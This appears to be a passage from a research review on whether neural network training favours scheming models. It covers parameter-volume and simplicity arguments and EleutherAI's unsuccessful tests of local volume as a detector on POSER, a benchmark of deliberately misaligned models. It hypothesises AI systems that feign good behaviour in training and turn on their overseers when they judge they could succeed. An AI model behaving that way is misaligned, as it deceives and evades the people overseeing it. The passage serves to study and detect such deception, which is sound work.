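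The best argument for a large deceptive region comes from degeneracy. If a schemer performs equally well in training whatever its long-term goal, the weights that encode the goal can vary without raising the loss, much like the incoming weights of an unused unit. But the weights that turn the goal into good behaviour have to work reliably, and each one that could vary freely in an honest model makes the deceptive region smaller.

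Simplifying the goal itself seems to save few parameters. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, points out that every model in the comparison already needs concepts such as honesty and reward, so a simpler goal can only shorten the pointer to the concept that serves as the goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

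Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training would favor simpler algorithms. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that they leave more parameters free for other work that raises performance. Then 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. But if training sampled solutions by volume, a 50-bit difference would make one kind of solution about 10^15 times as likely as the other, regardless of the network's size. An extra 50 bits of machinery for scheming would matter just as much.

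### Which algorithms count as simple

Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to specify it, but an algorithm with short code does not necessarily occupy a large volume of a neural network's parameter space. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that parameter space is biased towards functions that a narrow network could compute. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open whether this bias extends to all short programs, and what that would imply for practical optimisers. Belrose would be "shocked" if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

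In small networks, approximations to Kolmogorov complexity correlate with the probability of a function. But parity has a short program and occupies very little of a transformer's parameter space, so the length of an algorithm's description is not enough to determine how much parameter space it occupies.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks' known tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change makes scheming less likely. A schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The parity results support the general idea that sensitive functions occupy little of parameter space. However, a schemer's change in behaviour could depend on an inference from many parts of the input, in which case small changes to the input would rarely trigger it.

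A preference for simple solutions could also cause problems without deception. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may settle on a simplistic or dangerous alternative even when the data uniquely specify the right behaviour, because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases. The free-energy formula implies that enough data would correct a solution that gets the edge cases wrong, but not a schemer that gets them right for its own reasons.

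### Local volume as a detector

If deceptive reasoning depends on many precisely set weights, noise in the weights should disrupt it more easily, and the network should have a smaller local volume. EleutherAI, the research group that released Scherlis and Belrose's estimator, tested this on POSER, a benchmark for detecting models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group sampled 25 random directions in parameter space and measured how far the weights could move along each before the outputs changed by a set KL divergence, such as 0.01 nats.

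The baseline was the best method from the original POSER work, a method that adds noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. EleutherAI added a random vector at the model's 15th layer, at strengths from 0 to 20. At strengths of about 14 and above, the outputs of misaligned models changed more than those of aligned ones, as in the original work. With noise in the weights, the outputs of misaligned models changed slightly less on average, the opposite of what the idea predicts. Weight noise also separated the two groups poorly in either direction. The two methods still disagreed when EleutherAI restricted the weight noise to the 15th layer.

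A second test looked for individual inputs on which a model was behaving unusually. The table gives each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unusual input above a random normal one (0.5 is chance).

| What the score measures | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| How isolated the activations are from those on trusted data | 0.762 | 10 |
| Statistical distance of the activations from trusted data | 0.741 | 10 |
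| How isolated the estimated contributions of internal parts are | 0.730 | 10 |
| Statistical distance of the local volume measurements from trusted data | 0.572 | 10 |
| How small the local volume is | 0.380 | 8 |

The last average covers two fewer datasets, but the gap is large. A score of 0.380 means that unusual inputs tended to have larger local volumes. Reversing the score would raise it to 0.620, still well below the scores based on activations. EleutherAI became more pessimistic about local volume as a detector and had no plans to continue the work.

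Scherlis and Belrose had found that a poisoned image classifier ended training with a smaller local volume than a clean one, so the measure can detect some kinds of bad solution. Researchers chose the benchmark models' behaviour and trained it in directly, unlike that of the poisoned classifier or the schemers in the counting argument. The tests are good evidence against using local volume to detect such models, but we can infer little from them about how often ordinary training would produce a schemer.

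EleutherAI also tried to compare the built-in preferences of different architectures. The earlier paper *Neural Redshift* had suggested that random networks with larger weights and more layers compute more complex functions, so their local volumes should be smaller. EleutherAI varied the number of layers, the activation function and the scale of the weights, with 100 random starts for each setting. It did not find this pattern.

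Local volume did not predict learning on modular addition either. It generally fell during training, but networks with ReLUs had similar volumes to networks with GELUs, a smoother alternative, even though more of the GELU networks grokked. EleutherAI concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture which solutions a network tends to learn. Comparing architectures is a weaker test of the volume hypothesis itself, which compares regions within one parameter space. Two architectures have different parameter spaces, and a region of the same size can make up a different share of the good solutions in each.

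### From small networks to large models

Most experiments on whether volume predicts which solutions SGD finds compare networks that give different outputs on test data. The argument about deception concerns algorithms that give the same outputs throughout training, so the closest small-scale evidence comes from tasks whose algorithms are known. In that setting, Sager and colleagues changed which circuit a network learned by changing only the learning rule. Even an exact measurement of the volume of deceptive solutions might therefore not predict which solution a particular optimiser finds.

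Large language models are also trained in several stages, and the later stages start from pretrained weights. The share of the original initialisation distribution that leads to a solution may therefore matter less than what the model has already learned. As evidence that the path training takes can matter, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. If the path matters, the argument for deception, which no longer relies on counting, is that turning an existing goal into a long-term one is a short change that immediately improves performance once the model understands its training.

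Measuring the relevant volumes would require extreme precision. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the local volume of Pythia 31M at about 1 part in 10^360,000,000. An advantage of 10,000 bits, the larger of Hubinger's two examples, would change that exponent by about one part in 120,000. Carlsmith's 50 bits would change it by about one part in 24 million. Comparing two versions of the same network could cancel some of the error, but only if the estimator misses similar directions in both.
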